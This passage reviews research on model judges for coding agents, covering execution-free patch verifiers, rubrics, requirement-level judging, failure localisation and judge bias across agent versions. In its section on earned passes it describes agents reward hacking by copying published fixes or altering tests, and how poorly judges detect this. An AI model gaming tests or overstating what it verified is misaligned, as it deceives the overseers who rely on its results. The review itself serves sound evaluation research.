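| Judge | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Dockerless** | 81.0% | 72.1% |
| **General models with a prompt** | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% | 59.5% |
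| GLM-5 | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.4% | 58.5% |
| **Other trained verifiers** | | |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 66.7% | 62.9% |
| R2E-Gym Verifier | 64.3% | 55.1% |
| SWE-Gym Verifier | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| OpenHands Critic | 48.6% | 52.2% |

Dockerless led the best prompted model by 5.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8.2 on Multi-SWE-bench Flash. If the patches are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its AUC is about ±4 points on the first set and ±6 on the second.

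The four general models also received the reference patch but could not search the repository. Their answer format may explain part of their deficit. Zeng and colleagues describe reading only a 0 or 1 from each model, which leaves all accepted patches tied, whereas Dockerless gives a score that can still rank them.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Dockerless with different numbers of questions. With no questions, and therefore no search, its AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 78.3%, already above GPT-5.4's. Four questions raised it to 81.0%, while six gave 79.6% and eight gave 80.3%. The search added at most 2.7 points, probably because a reference patch already reveals much of what a judge would otherwise have to look for. Even this gain may be slightly overstated, because they compared the numbers of questions on the same patches they used for the final result.

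### A checklist for each issue

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, by researchers at Scale AI, an agent explores the repository and writes a rubric for the issue before any judging begins. The method uses neither the reference patch nor the hidden tests. The rubric's criteria fall into four groups: whether the edits are in the right place and no larger than necessary, whether they meet the issue's requirements, whether they leave tests and unrelated code intact, and whether the changed code should run as intended. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential).

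A second model grades each candidate. It sees only the issue, the rubric and the patch, and marks each criterion as met or not. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i* and *s*ᵢ is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 otherwise, the patch scores

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A patch that meets criteria with weights 3 and 1 but fails one with weight 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67.

The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to select patches. Two models each generated 16 patches for every task in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5 graded the patches. The table shows the share of tasks that the selected patches resolved.

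| Method of selection | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other candidates | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Model that reads only the issue and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Best possible choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

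The rubric closed 62.5% of the gap between random and best possible selection for Qwen3-32B and 56% for Qwen3-Coder. The model that read only the issue and the patch closed 50% and 41%.

Running tests written by an agent worked less well than either method, so execution is no advantage if the tests are weak. Combining the rubric and the tests worked better than using either alone, and *R2E-Gym* found the same for its text verifier and generated tests.

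The researchers also had Sonnet 4.5 write rubrics from the issue text alone. With these rubrics, selection fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, to slightly below the model's result without a rubric, and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. For an issue about the markup for keyboard shortcuts, the rubric written without repository access referred to the file that "contains HTML generation logic", while the rubric written with access named the class and the file. A precise criterion is easier to grade, but it can exclude a correct fix made in a different class or file.

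### Where the rubric and the tests disagree

For patches by Qwen3-32B, the rubric scores had an AUC of 88.6% in predicting whether a patch passed the hidden tests. Most patches that passed scored between 0.85 and 1.0, while many that failed scored around 0.4 to 0.5.

Some of the disagreements reveal faults that the tests miss. In matplotlib-26291, saving a figure with a small inset chart caused a crash. One patch returned a box of zero size whenever the drawing component was missing. This stopped the crash and passed the tests, but matplotlib then ignored the inset when it cropped the saved figure. The patch scored low on the rubric, partly because the rubric required the inset to keep its position and size.

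Other disagreements come from overspecified criteria. The same matplotlib rubric also required the patch to set a particular attribute before a particular call, which is only one way to fix the bug. For django-13417, a criterion limited changes to lines 1218 to 1230 of one file. These faults resemble those of overspecified tests. The grading model has no way to detect that a criterion is unnecessary.

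To estimate how common each kind is, the researchers examined 100 tasks and treated a score below 0.7 as a rejection. When the rubric rejected a patch that had passed the tests, 54% of the failed criteria raised a useful point, most often that the patch missed the underlying cause or an edge case. The other 46% were overspecified, redundant or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 both graded the patches and made these classifications, so human reviewers would need to confirm the 54% figure.

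Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tested the idea on a more varied set of 7,291 labelled patches from 15 systems. They told the agent to write only criteria that any correct implementation could meet. The average per-task AUC was 82.6%. The rubric ranked every correct patch above every wrong one in 27% of the tasks but did no better than guessing in 9%.

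The rubric is less reliable as a yes-or-no judge. Correct patches scored 0.836 on average, and 17.9% of the wrong ones scored at least as high. A threshold at that level would also reject up to half of the correct patches. The scores separate correct patches from wrong ones less well for strong agents, whose failed patches satisfy many of the criteria. For the weakest agent, correct patches scored 0.480 higher than wrong ones on average, but for the strongest the difference was only 0.062.

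A new rubric for the same task can also change the result. When Gerek and colleagues had the agent write the rubric again, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average. Regrading with the same rubric changed scores only about a quarter as much. A team comparing several patches for one issue should therefore use the same rubric for all of them. Averaging over several rubrics would probably make the ranking more stable.

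### Accuracies that cannot be compared

It is tempting to rank the methods by their headline results, because on a balanced sample the accuracy of a yes-or-no judge equals its AUC. By that reasoning, the certificate's 93.0% would beat the rubric's 88.6% and the 81.0% of Dockerless. But each result comes from different patches and different information:

- The 93.0% is for Opus 4.5 on 200 patches by one agent, with the reference patch and the hidden tests in view.
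- The 81.0% is for a much smaller model on 500 patches by several agents, with the reference patch but without the hidden tests.
- The 88.6% is for patches by Qwen3-32B, which resolves less than a quarter of the tasks, with neither the reference patch nor the hidden tests.

The two AUC figures for rubrics are not directly comparable either. The 88.6% pools patches from all tasks, so giving higher scores on easy tasks raises a rubric's AUC. Gerek and colleagues' 82.6% counts only comparisons within a task, and the agents and models also differed.

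Selection results such as 54.2% are resolve rates, not accuracies, and they depend heavily on the candidate patches. Choosing at random from the same patches gives 39.6%. The figures that Li and colleagues report for RETRACE are also resolve rates.

The comparisons within each study are more informative. The certificate improved on free-form searching, Dockerless ranked patches better than the other judges Zeng and colleagues tested, and rubrics selected better patches than a direct verdict did. These results don't show which of the three methods is best, which would require all three to judge the same patches with the same underlying model and the same information.

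### What each judge must be given

The table compares the methods as their developers tested them.

| | Certificate | Dockerless | Agentic Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patch | Yes, in the test with 200 patches | Yes | No |
| Hidden tests | Yes | No | No |
| Access to the repository | While judging | While judging | Only while writing the rubric |
| Runs the patched code | No | No | No |
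| Published cost | 38 steps per patch with Opus 4.5 | About 180 seconds per patch | $0.245 per task, plus $0.003 per patch |
| Usable on an issue with no known fix | Not as tested | No | Yes |

The cost of judging with a rubric is mostly fixed, because the agent explores the repository once per issue. Judging 16 patches cost $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for having an agent write and run tests. Gerek and colleagues report similar costs, with a median of $0.25 per rubric and $0.005 per patch, so the rubric accounts for nearly all the cost of judging a single patch.

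Dockerless repeats its search for every patch, but this matters little in reinforcement learning, where an agent's run took 2,308 seconds on average and the verdict added only 7.2% to the total time. It also needs a reference patch, which is acceptable there because the training tasks come from issues that developers have already fixed.

The certificate could be adapted to a live issue by replacing the tests with requirements from the issue text. The agent would then have to decide what correct behaviour is, which the visible tests had previously defined. Comparing two new patches would not avoid this problem, because two equivalent patches can both be wrong.

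The rubric method can be applied directly to a live issue, but its accuracy there is less certain than the benchmark results suggest. Gerek and colleagues set the number of criteria from the length of the reference patch, so a new issue, which has no reference patch, would need another rule. The models may also have memorized the published fixes for SWE-bench tasks. Their rubrics distinguished correct patches from wrong ones with an AUC of 87.2% when the correct patches resembled the reference, but only 76.3% when they were written differently. Memorization could explain this gap, as could criteria that favour the most obvious fix. A team with a private repository could check this by writing rubrics for issues it has already fixed and grading patches whose correctness it knows.

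## Judging how the agent worked

A user can learn things from a run's trajectory that the final patch doesn't show, such as which requirements the agent met, where a failed run went wrong, or whether a passing run passed legitimately. Each of these questions is a separate task for a judge and needs its own reference labels: a verdict on every requirement for the first, a step number for the second, and a decision about the whole run for the third. A judge may do well on one of these tasks and badly on the others.

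### Which requirements the agent met

A single pass-or-fail label is not very informative when an agent has finished half of a long task. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed having a second agent check such work one requirement at a time. Their benchmark, DevAI, has 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task is to generate images with hidden text. The agent must write the script by following a blog post, save the images at a given resolution, and create control images that contain the word "FUTURE". Each of these requirements depends on the one before it.

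Three agent systems, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted the tasks using GPT-4o. Three experts then judged every requirement separately and discussed their judgments until they agreed. Before the discussions, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. By the experts' consensus, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each met a little under 45% of the requirements, or 29% if a requirement counts only when its prerequisites are also met. These two systems each completed one task in full.

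Zhuge and colleagues designed their judge with eight modules and kept five. The five map the project's files and dependencies, locate the files a requirement refers to, read them, extract relevant passages from the trajectory, and decide whether the agent met the requirement. The researchers dropped a memory of earlier verdicts because one wrong verdict could lead to others. They also dropped a planning module, which was unstable, and a code search module, which added little in projects of a few hundred lines.

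The table shows how often each judge matched the experts' consensus. The first row is calculated from the share of requirements that the experts considered met.

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every requirement unmet | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary model judge, no trajectory | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Ordinary model judge, with trajectory | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
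| Judge agent, no trajectory | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Judge agent, with trajectory | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average of the single experts | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The judge agent came about as close to the consensus as a typical expert, though not as close as the majority vote. This comparison favours the experts because they formed the consensus themselves. But Zhuge and colleagues chose the judge's modules using results on these tasks, so it might do slightly worse on new tasks.

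The trajectory helped the judge agent little, adding 3.6 points for MetaGPT, 2.7 for GPT-Pilot and nothing for OpenHands. Most of the improvement came from finding and reading the right files. For OpenHands, agreement rose from 65.0% with the deciding module alone to 90.4% once the judge could map the project and locate and read its files. The files an agent leaves behind often show whether it met a requirement. The trajectory should matter more for instructions about the process. For example, the image task also tells the agent to check the hidden text by hand, but none of the three requirements covers this.

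The experts needed 86.5 hours, which would cost about $1,300 at the $15 an hour that Zhuge and colleagues assume. The judge agent took two hours and cost $31. The ordinary model judge finished in 11 minutes but cost almost as much, $30, because it did not select the relevant text before judging.

A judge that is usually right about individual requirements can still be wrong about many tasks. A DevAI task has 6.6 requirements on average. If a judge is right about each one 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of a task's verdicts right only about half the time. The judge agent credited GPT-Pilot with three completed tasks, while the experts found one. *OpenComputer* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, found a similar effect. Its model judge agreed with human annotators on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 95 of 120 tasks (79%). Checks written as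 code agreed with them on 97.3% of items and 113 tasks (94%).

### Newer agents, mixed results

Later studies only partly confirm the result of Zhuge and colleagues, whose agents date from 2024. The strongest support comes from *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow skills, meaning written instructions for a type of work. Its judge and human reviewers agreed on 96% of 941 decisions about the results and process of runs by Claude Opus 4.8, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. *Trace2Eval* (2026) reports that its judge agent agreed with reviewers about usability 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for people. But they only had to agree on whether a grade was zero or higher, which is easier than giving the same grade.

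*PersonaCodeBench* (2026), which simulates users with particular wishes working with a coding agent, found much lower agreement. Two experts reviewed 148 of its judge's verdicts of "satisfied", "unmet" or "unresolved". After a correction for how the researchers chose the sample, the judge matched the experts on 71.0% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.47. The experts agreed with 89.2% of the judge's "satisfied" verdicts, but the judge gave that verdict to only 74.5% of the requirements they considered satisfied. Most of the verdicts came from sessions still in progress, when the evidence may have been incomplete.

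Judges can also find too many faults in the process. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents wrote code to convert neuroscience data, and two judge agents rated the decisions behind that code. The judges caught most of the flawed decisions that human reviewers had identified but also flagged many that the reviewers had not. Even with a human-written reference solution, the judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.50. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.73, so the judges seem to have applied a similar standard that differed from the reviewers'.

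Agreement may depend mainly on how concrete a requirement is. Two reviewers can easily agree on whether an image has the right resolution, but may disagree on whether a data-processing choice was sound. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is untested.

### Where a failed run went wrong

Benchmarks for locating failures usually ask a person or a model to mark the first mistake in a failed run, and they treat that step as the correct answer. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* compares such marks with a measurement. It restarts the agent from successive points in its own failed run and counts how often it succeeds. If *h*ₜ is the history up to step *t* and *B* is the maximum number of steps, the value at that point is

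$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t,\; B-t \text{ steps left}]$$

The loss at step *t* is *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ). In a failed run the value ends at zero, so the losses add up to the chance of success at the start. If an agent solves a task half the time and the value falls from 0.5 to 0.2 at one step of a failed run, that step accounts for 60% of the total loss.

To restart a run, the researchers repeat its recorded commands in a fresh container and check that the outputs match. They then give the agent the same history, let it continue, and use the hidden tests to check whether it succeeded. They make eight restarts at regular points and up to 32 where the value seems to fall. A failed run takes 331 restarts on average.

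The method only works for tasks that the agent sometimes solves. In the main experiment, Qwen3.6-27B worked on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and it solved only 21 of them between two and six times in eight attempts. Those 21 tasks supplied 47 failed runs that the researchers could reconstruct exactly.

In one run, the agent worked on a matplotlib bug in subfigure spacing. Nine of 32 restarts after step 5 succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided that the fault must be in a different class and searched for it. The search changed nothing in the repository, but none of the 32 restarts after step 6 succeeded. Three judges blamed step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the human annotator blamed step 20. OpenAI's o3 blamed step 49, a passing test run.

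### How well judges agree on the step

Four OpenAI models marked the first mistake in the 47 failed runs and in 10 successful ones, without being told which runs had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 and a person with a software engineering background did the same for 30 of the failed runs and all 10 successful ones.

| Judge | Successful runs with a "mistake" | Failed runs with "no mistake" | Same answer in three attempts |
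|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 | 15 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 10 | 11 of 47 | 6 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 47 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 10 | 11 of 30 | not tested |
| Human annotator | 1 of 10 | 7 of 30 | not tested |

The instructions defined a mistake as one that contributes to a wrong outcome, so a successful run contains none, even if the agent went wrong and recovered. The two GPT-6 models almost always reported a mistake, whether or not the run had failed. They were also the most consistent, so consistency did not indicate accuracy here.

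GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for 21 of the 57 runs, counting cases where both found no mistake. Their answers were within three steps of each other for only three more runs. The two GPT-6 models gave the same answer for 52 runs, probably because they are closely related. The person and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer for 15 of the 30 failed runs.

The marks also matched poorly with the measured drops in the agent's chance of success. The four judges marked 162 steps in the failed runs, of which only seven were at the largest drop, 67 came before it and 88 came after. The measured chance did not fall at 107 of the marked steps (66%). The person did little better, with two of 23 marks at the largest drop and 18 after it.

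Limits of the measurement partly explain these results. Many of the marked steps had only 16 restarts on each side, too few to distinguish a small loss from none. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, so no single step was responsible for most of the failure. When the researchers simulated the whole procedure on their measured curves, the procedure found the step with the largest drop in only 28% of the repetitions and came within three steps of it in 47%.

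The judges and the curve also measure different things. A judge is meant to identify a step that was wrong given the evidence at the time, while the curve shows where this particular agent lost its chance of success. A wrong step doesn't reduce that chance if the agent usually recovers from it, and a stronger model might recover where this one did not.

The point of no return is easier to establish than the decisive step. The study defines it as the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15%, with a margin for sampling error. Of the 162 marks, 43 came after this point, too late for a warning to help.

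A system that restarts failing runs has to detect when the agent's chances of success have dropped. In an offline calculation, restarting at the point suggested by the curve raised success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the point marked by a judge lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the judges would also have restarted many successful runs. The calculation assumes that a system using the curve would never restart a successful run, so 57% is optimistic. The researchers also actually restarted 30 of the failed runs, eight times each, and 39% of the restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued.

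Repeating the test with a smaller agent, Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results for the marks. The two GPT-6 judges labelled a step as a mistake in all ten successful runs, and only 14 of 240 answers from the four judges identified the step with the largest drop. But all four main judges came from one company, and there was only one human annotator, so the study can't measure how often people would agree. Tests of such judges should include successful runs, allow "no mistake" as an answer, and count near agreement separately from exact agreement.

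### How detailed a step label can be

Some judges describe every step instead of looking for one mistake. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) sort agent behaviour into 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories. In the failed run on django-14411, for example, the agent noted that it could not run a Django server and submitted its patch anyway. The submission counts as the action "executing", the sub-action "terminating" and the detailed category "terminate rollout with submission".

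The table shows agreement at each level. The first two columns of results use Cohen's kappa and the last uses Fleiss's kappa.

| Level | Two people, 90 passages | One person and one model, 36 passages | Three models, 523 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Sub-action | 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Detailed category | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.65 |

People agreed well on the ten broad actions but chose the same detailed category for only 30% of passages. A judge's accuracy on the detailed categories is therefore not meaningful, because there is no settled answer to score it against.

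The three models agreed with each other on detailed categories much more often than people did. The models may apply the written definitions more consistently, or they may share tendencies that people don't. The two figures also come from different samples, and the models' figure covers only passages that all three had picked out. Agreement between models therefore can't replace human labels.

These categories describe what kind of step the agent took, not whether it was a good one. Gao and colleagues looked for a link to outcomes. They found that agents recognised a limit to what they could check but submitted anyway in 4 of 16 unresolved runs and 1 of 16 resolved runs. A difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. A few narrow questions about the quality of the work would probably give more reliable labels than 120 categories. One is whether the agent ran a check that failed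 before its edit and passed afterwards.

### Whether the agent earned its pass

Agents have sometimes passed a benchmark's tests without doing the intended work, for example by copying a published fix or altering tests, which researchers call reward hacking. The hidden tests can't detect it, so someone has to examine the run to supply the reference label.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a test set of 517 coding trajectories, 268 with reward hacking and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the trajectories, and three software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged trajectories one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. This score is an average over the two classes, not the share of reward hacks detected. Because the classes are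 about the same size, a coin flip would score around 50%.

Comparison probably helps because a suspicious step stands out next to honest runs. The models did better when a group contained more honest runs. But the trajectories are synthetic, and Deshpande and colleagues excluded obvious cases, so the scores may not apply to real runs.

*BenchShield* (2026) reports even worse results for a model that received only the task, the trajectory and the test outcome. On 40 trajectories, it missed 65% of the unearned passes and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. With equal numbers of both, only about 36% of its flags would be correct. The sample is small, but the failure has a plausible cause. The trajectory shows what the agent tried to do, but the grading code and its records are needed to tell whether the attempt affected the result. A judge should have access to these records too.

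Two judges agreed far more often in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which uses machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87, but they sometimes made the same mistake. *BAITBENCH* also compared them with human labels on 25 cases, most of them difficult. Each judge matched the human label on 19, and both were wrong on 5 of the 23 cases where they agreed. The error rate would be lower on a random sample.

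Identifying the exact steps that make a result unearned is harder than judging the whole run. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called HackBench and concluded that current research agents do not identify these steps well enough.

Even a good judge wrongly flags many earned passes if unearned ones are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 passing runs are unearned, and a judge detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 18 unearned and 49 earned passes, so its precision is only 27%, and a team that removed every flagged run would discard mostly earned passes.

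*FrogNano* (2026) deals with this problem in two stages. Simple rules first flag suspicious runs on SWE-bench Verified, and a model judge then tries to discard the false alarms. The judge's instructions warn that most flagged runs are innocent and tell it to say so when the evidence is unclear. This filtering can raise precision, but the judge never reviews runs that the rules missed. To estimate recall, people would also have to review a random sample of unflagged runs.

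### Long logs and cited steps

The runs in the restart study averaged 61 steps, and the smaller agent's runs averaged 85. Logs of that length can exceed a judge's input limit, especially when the judge compares several runs at once. Deshpande and colleagues limited each group to ten trajectories because several of their models accepted at most 200,000 tokens.

Cutting a log can remove the evidence a verdict depends on. The judge may miss the final test run if the end is cut, or an edit that the agent later reversed if the middle is cut. *OpenComputer* first has the judge read the agent's reasoning and actions and choose the few steps most likely to contain evidence for each criterion. This makes long runs manageable, but the judge can overlook a step that seems unimportant, such as the search in the matplotlib run. Its results were also weaker for programs that rely heavily on the terminal,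 because the judge saw only a small part of the terminal's contents.

A summary is shorter but may replace evidence with the agent's claims. In the django-14411 run, the agent wrote that its changes had been "successfully applied". A summary could easily turn this into a claim that the fix worked, although the agent had not tested it. Summaries for a judge should therefore keep commands, exit codes and test results verbatim.

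A judge's verdict is easier to check if the judge must cite a step number and quote the log. Gao and colleagues' tool attaches a quotation to every label. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear at the cited step, which catches invented evidence, but it cannot check whether the quotation supports the verdict. For example, o3 attributed the failure of the matplotlib run to step 49, which was a real step, but the agent had lost its chance of success long before.

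Some verdicts depend on something the agent did not do, which a quotation from the log cannot prove. To conclude that an agent never ran the tests, a judge needs the complete list of commands, which a program can search more reliably than a model can. If part of the log is missing, "cannot tell" is the right answer. A team can measure the effect of shortening logs by having the judge assess full and shortened versions of the same runs and counting how many verdicts change. Some would change even with identical logs, so the team also needs to repeat the judgement on the full version to see how often that happens.

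## Comparing two agents with the same judge

When a team changes its agent's model or scaffold, it can use the same judge to compare the new version with the old one. But the judge's error rates may differ between the two versions because they write different patches. That difference can be larger than the improvement the team is trying to measure.

### How the judge distorts the difference

Suppose the old agent resolves 70% of its tasks and the new agent resolves 72%. If the judge accepts 90% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones from both agents, it accepts 75% of the old agent's patches and 76% of the new agent's. The measured gain is in the right direction but only half the true gain.

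Now suppose the new agent's patches are more convincing, so that the judge accepts 92% of the correct ones and 55% of the wrong ones. Its acceptance rates for the two agents are then

$$0.90 \times 0.70 + 0.40 \times 0.30 = 75.0\%$$

$$0.92 \times 0.72 + 0.55 \times 0.28 = 81.6\%$$

The judge reports a gain of 6.6 points, more than three times the true gain of 2.

In general, let *θ* again be the true solve rate, *s* and *f* the judge's acceptance rates on correct and wrong patches, and *q* the judged rate. The subscripts *o* and *n* stand for the old and new agent, *D* is the true gain *θ*ₙ − *θ*ₒ, and *J*ₒ is the judge's Youden index for the old agent, *s*ₒ − *f*ₒ. The judged gain has two parts:

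$$q_n - q_o = J_o D + \delta$$

$$\delta = (s_n - s_o)\,\theta_n + (f_n - f_o)(1-\theta_n)$$

The first part is the gain the judge would report if its error rates had not changed. The second, *δ*, is the effect of the change in those rates. In the example, the first part is 0.5 × 2 = 1 point and *δ* is 5.6 points. The comparison error, which is the judged gain minus the true gain, is therefore

$$\delta - (1-J_o)D = 5.6 - 1.0 = 4.6 \text{ points}$$

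Li takes this decomposition from older work on measurement error and applies it to successive versions of coding agents. Close comparisons are the least reliable because the first part shrinks as *D* gets smaller, but *δ* does not. The error can also hide an improvement. If the judge accepted 90% of the new agent's correct patches but only 30% of its wrong ones, the measured change would be a loss of 1.8 points.

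### Correcting with the old agent's error rates

A team that has labelled the old agent's patches may want to reuse those labels to correct the new agent's judged solve rate. With the old agent's rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction puts the new agent's solve rate at

$$\frac{81.6\% - 40\%}{0.5} = 83.3\%$$

After the correction, the apparent gain over the old agent's 70% is 13.3 points, twice the uncorrected gain. The correction removes the shrinkage in the first part of the formula, but it also divides *δ* by *J*ₒ. The comparison error therefore becomes 5.6/0.5, or 11.3 points when calculated from unrounded values.

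If *δ* is zero, the same correction recovers the true gain exactly. If *δ* is large compared with the true gain, the correction usually makes the comparison worse, and more so when the judge is weak. The correction would give the correct 72% if it used the new agent's own rates (92% and 55%), but estimating those rates requires labels for the new agent's patches.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) independently derives the same error for any number of agents that share one set of calibration labels. Two agents swap ranks when the difference between their errors exceeds the true difference in solve rate. The paper also shows that asking the same judge many times and taking the majority verdict does not reliably help. If the judge accepts a particular wrong patch 60% of the time, a majority of many calls will accept it almost every time.

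### Thirty-five agents and three judges

How much this matters depends on how large *δ* is for real agents. Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* measured *δ* on SWE-bench Verified, using 35 public submissions that all ran on mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, with different models, settings and scaffold versions. Their solve rates on 250 tasks ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%. Each judge saw the repository's name, the issue and the patch, and returned a verdict with a probability.

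Li planned to use four judges, but the provider of Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts partway through, so the main analysis covers the other three judges on 8,743 patches. The table shows their error rates across the 35 agents.

| Judge | Median false acceptance rate | Range across agents | Median false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
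| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

The wide ranges could have arisen even if the error did not depend on the agent, because agents fail on different tasks, and wrong patches may be harder to recognise on some tasks than on others. Li therefore compared each agent's failed patches only with other agents' failed patches for the same task, and did the same for correct patches. He then shuffled the verdicts among agents within each of these groups thousands of times. If a judge's errors depended only on the task and the test result, the real verdicts would look like the shuffled ones, but they differed for all three judges (*p* = 0.0001).

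The judges accepted failed patches from strong agents more often than failed patches from weak ones, even within the same task. The rank correlation between an agent's solve rate and the excess acceptance of its failed patches was 0.76 to 0.87, depending on the judge. The top half of agents had a false acceptance rate 21 to 26 points higher than the bottom half. The judges also accepted more of the strong agents' correct patches, but this difference was smaller, so they were worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones when the agent was strong.

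Gerek and colleagues found a similar pattern with rubrics from an agent that had explored the repository, so repository access alone may not remove the problem.

Li does not identify the cause. It cannot be the agents' closing messages, because the judges did not see them in this experiment. A plausible explanation is that strong agents make subtler mistakes, but a test of a related idea gave contradictory results. On an earlier set of web-agent runs, judges accepted failures more often when other agents solved the same task, which suggested that the failures were near misses. On SWE-bench, however, false acceptance was 38 to 48 points lower on tasks that every other agent solved than on tasks that none did. Strong agents fail mainly on hard tasks, so this pattern probably raises their overall false acceptance rates further.

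### The same pattern with OpenHands

All 35 agents used one scaffold, so the pattern might have been specific to that scaffold. After finishing the main study, Li ran the same three judges on eight public submissions labelled OpenHands, a different scaffold, for the same 250 tasks. This gave 1,981 patches with verdicts from all three judges.

The correlation between solve rate and excess false acceptance was even higher, at 0.91 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.98 for GPT-5 mini and 0.95 for GPT-6 Sol. The judges' false acceptance rates were 18 to 28 points higher for the four strongest submissions than for the four weakest. The average correlation stayed above 0.91 when any one submission was left out.

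This makes it unlikely that mini-SWE-agent alone produced the pattern. But Li reused the tasks and the judges, so the follow-up does not show what would happen on new issues. The eight submissions differ in model, date and computing budget as well as ability. They include no pairs of old and new versions chosen in advance, so they provide no new evidence about release decisions.

### Could the labels explain it?

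Some of these false acceptances may be correct patches that failed a bad test. Comparing patches within a task does not remove this problem. If a test is overspecified, a strong agent's failed patch is more likely to be correct than a weak agent's, and a judge is right to accept a correct patch.

Li checked this by having GPT-5.5 adjudicate 489 patches. The model received the issue, the candidate patch, the reference patch and the developers' tests, but not the test result or the judges' verdicts. The table shows how often it disagreed with the tests.

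| Test result and judges' verdicts | Patches | Adjudicator disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, but at least two judges accepted | 175 | 41 (23.4%) |
| Passed, but at least two judges rejected | 175 | 86 (49.1%) |
| Failed, and all judges rejected | 69 | 2 (2.9%) |
| Passed, and all judges accepted | 70 | 2 (2.9%) |

For 18 of the 41 disputed failures, the adjudicator flagged the tests as possibly requiring more than the issue did. However, it did not dispute strong agents' failures more often than weak agents' (the rank correlation with solve rate was −0.003). When Li adjusted the error rates for the disputed labels, the average false acceptance rates fell by only 2 to 4 points, and their correlation with solve rate hardly changed.

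The check is therefore evidence against label errors as the main explanation, but it is not conclusive. It covered only five accepted failures per agent, too few to rule out a moderate trend. The adjudicator is also a language model, so it may wrongly accept the same patches as the judges. Its access to the reference patch may instead have biased it toward rejecting patches. Li has prepared the same 489 patches for two human reviewers, but neither has yet labelled any.

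### Twenty upgrades

A judge can rank a broad set of agents well even if its error rates vary. The judges' rankings of the 35 agents had a Kendall correlation of 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking by tests, so they put roughly 86% to 90% of pairs in the right order. But most of those pairs are easy to order because the agents' solve rates are far apart.

To examine harder comparisons, Li chose 20 pairs of successive agent versions before collecting any verdicts. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the others changed the scaffold, the reasoning effort or the model variant. According to the tests, nine of the new versions were clearly better, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference above zero. The other eleven comparisons were inconclusive.

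With three judges, this gives 60 comparisons. Li found a statistically detectable distortion from agent-dependent error in 32 of them. The table shows the results by judge. A decision counts as different if the judge and the tests disagree on whether the new version was better, worse or neither.

| Judge | Detectable distortion | Different decision | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, corrected with the old version's rates |
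|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

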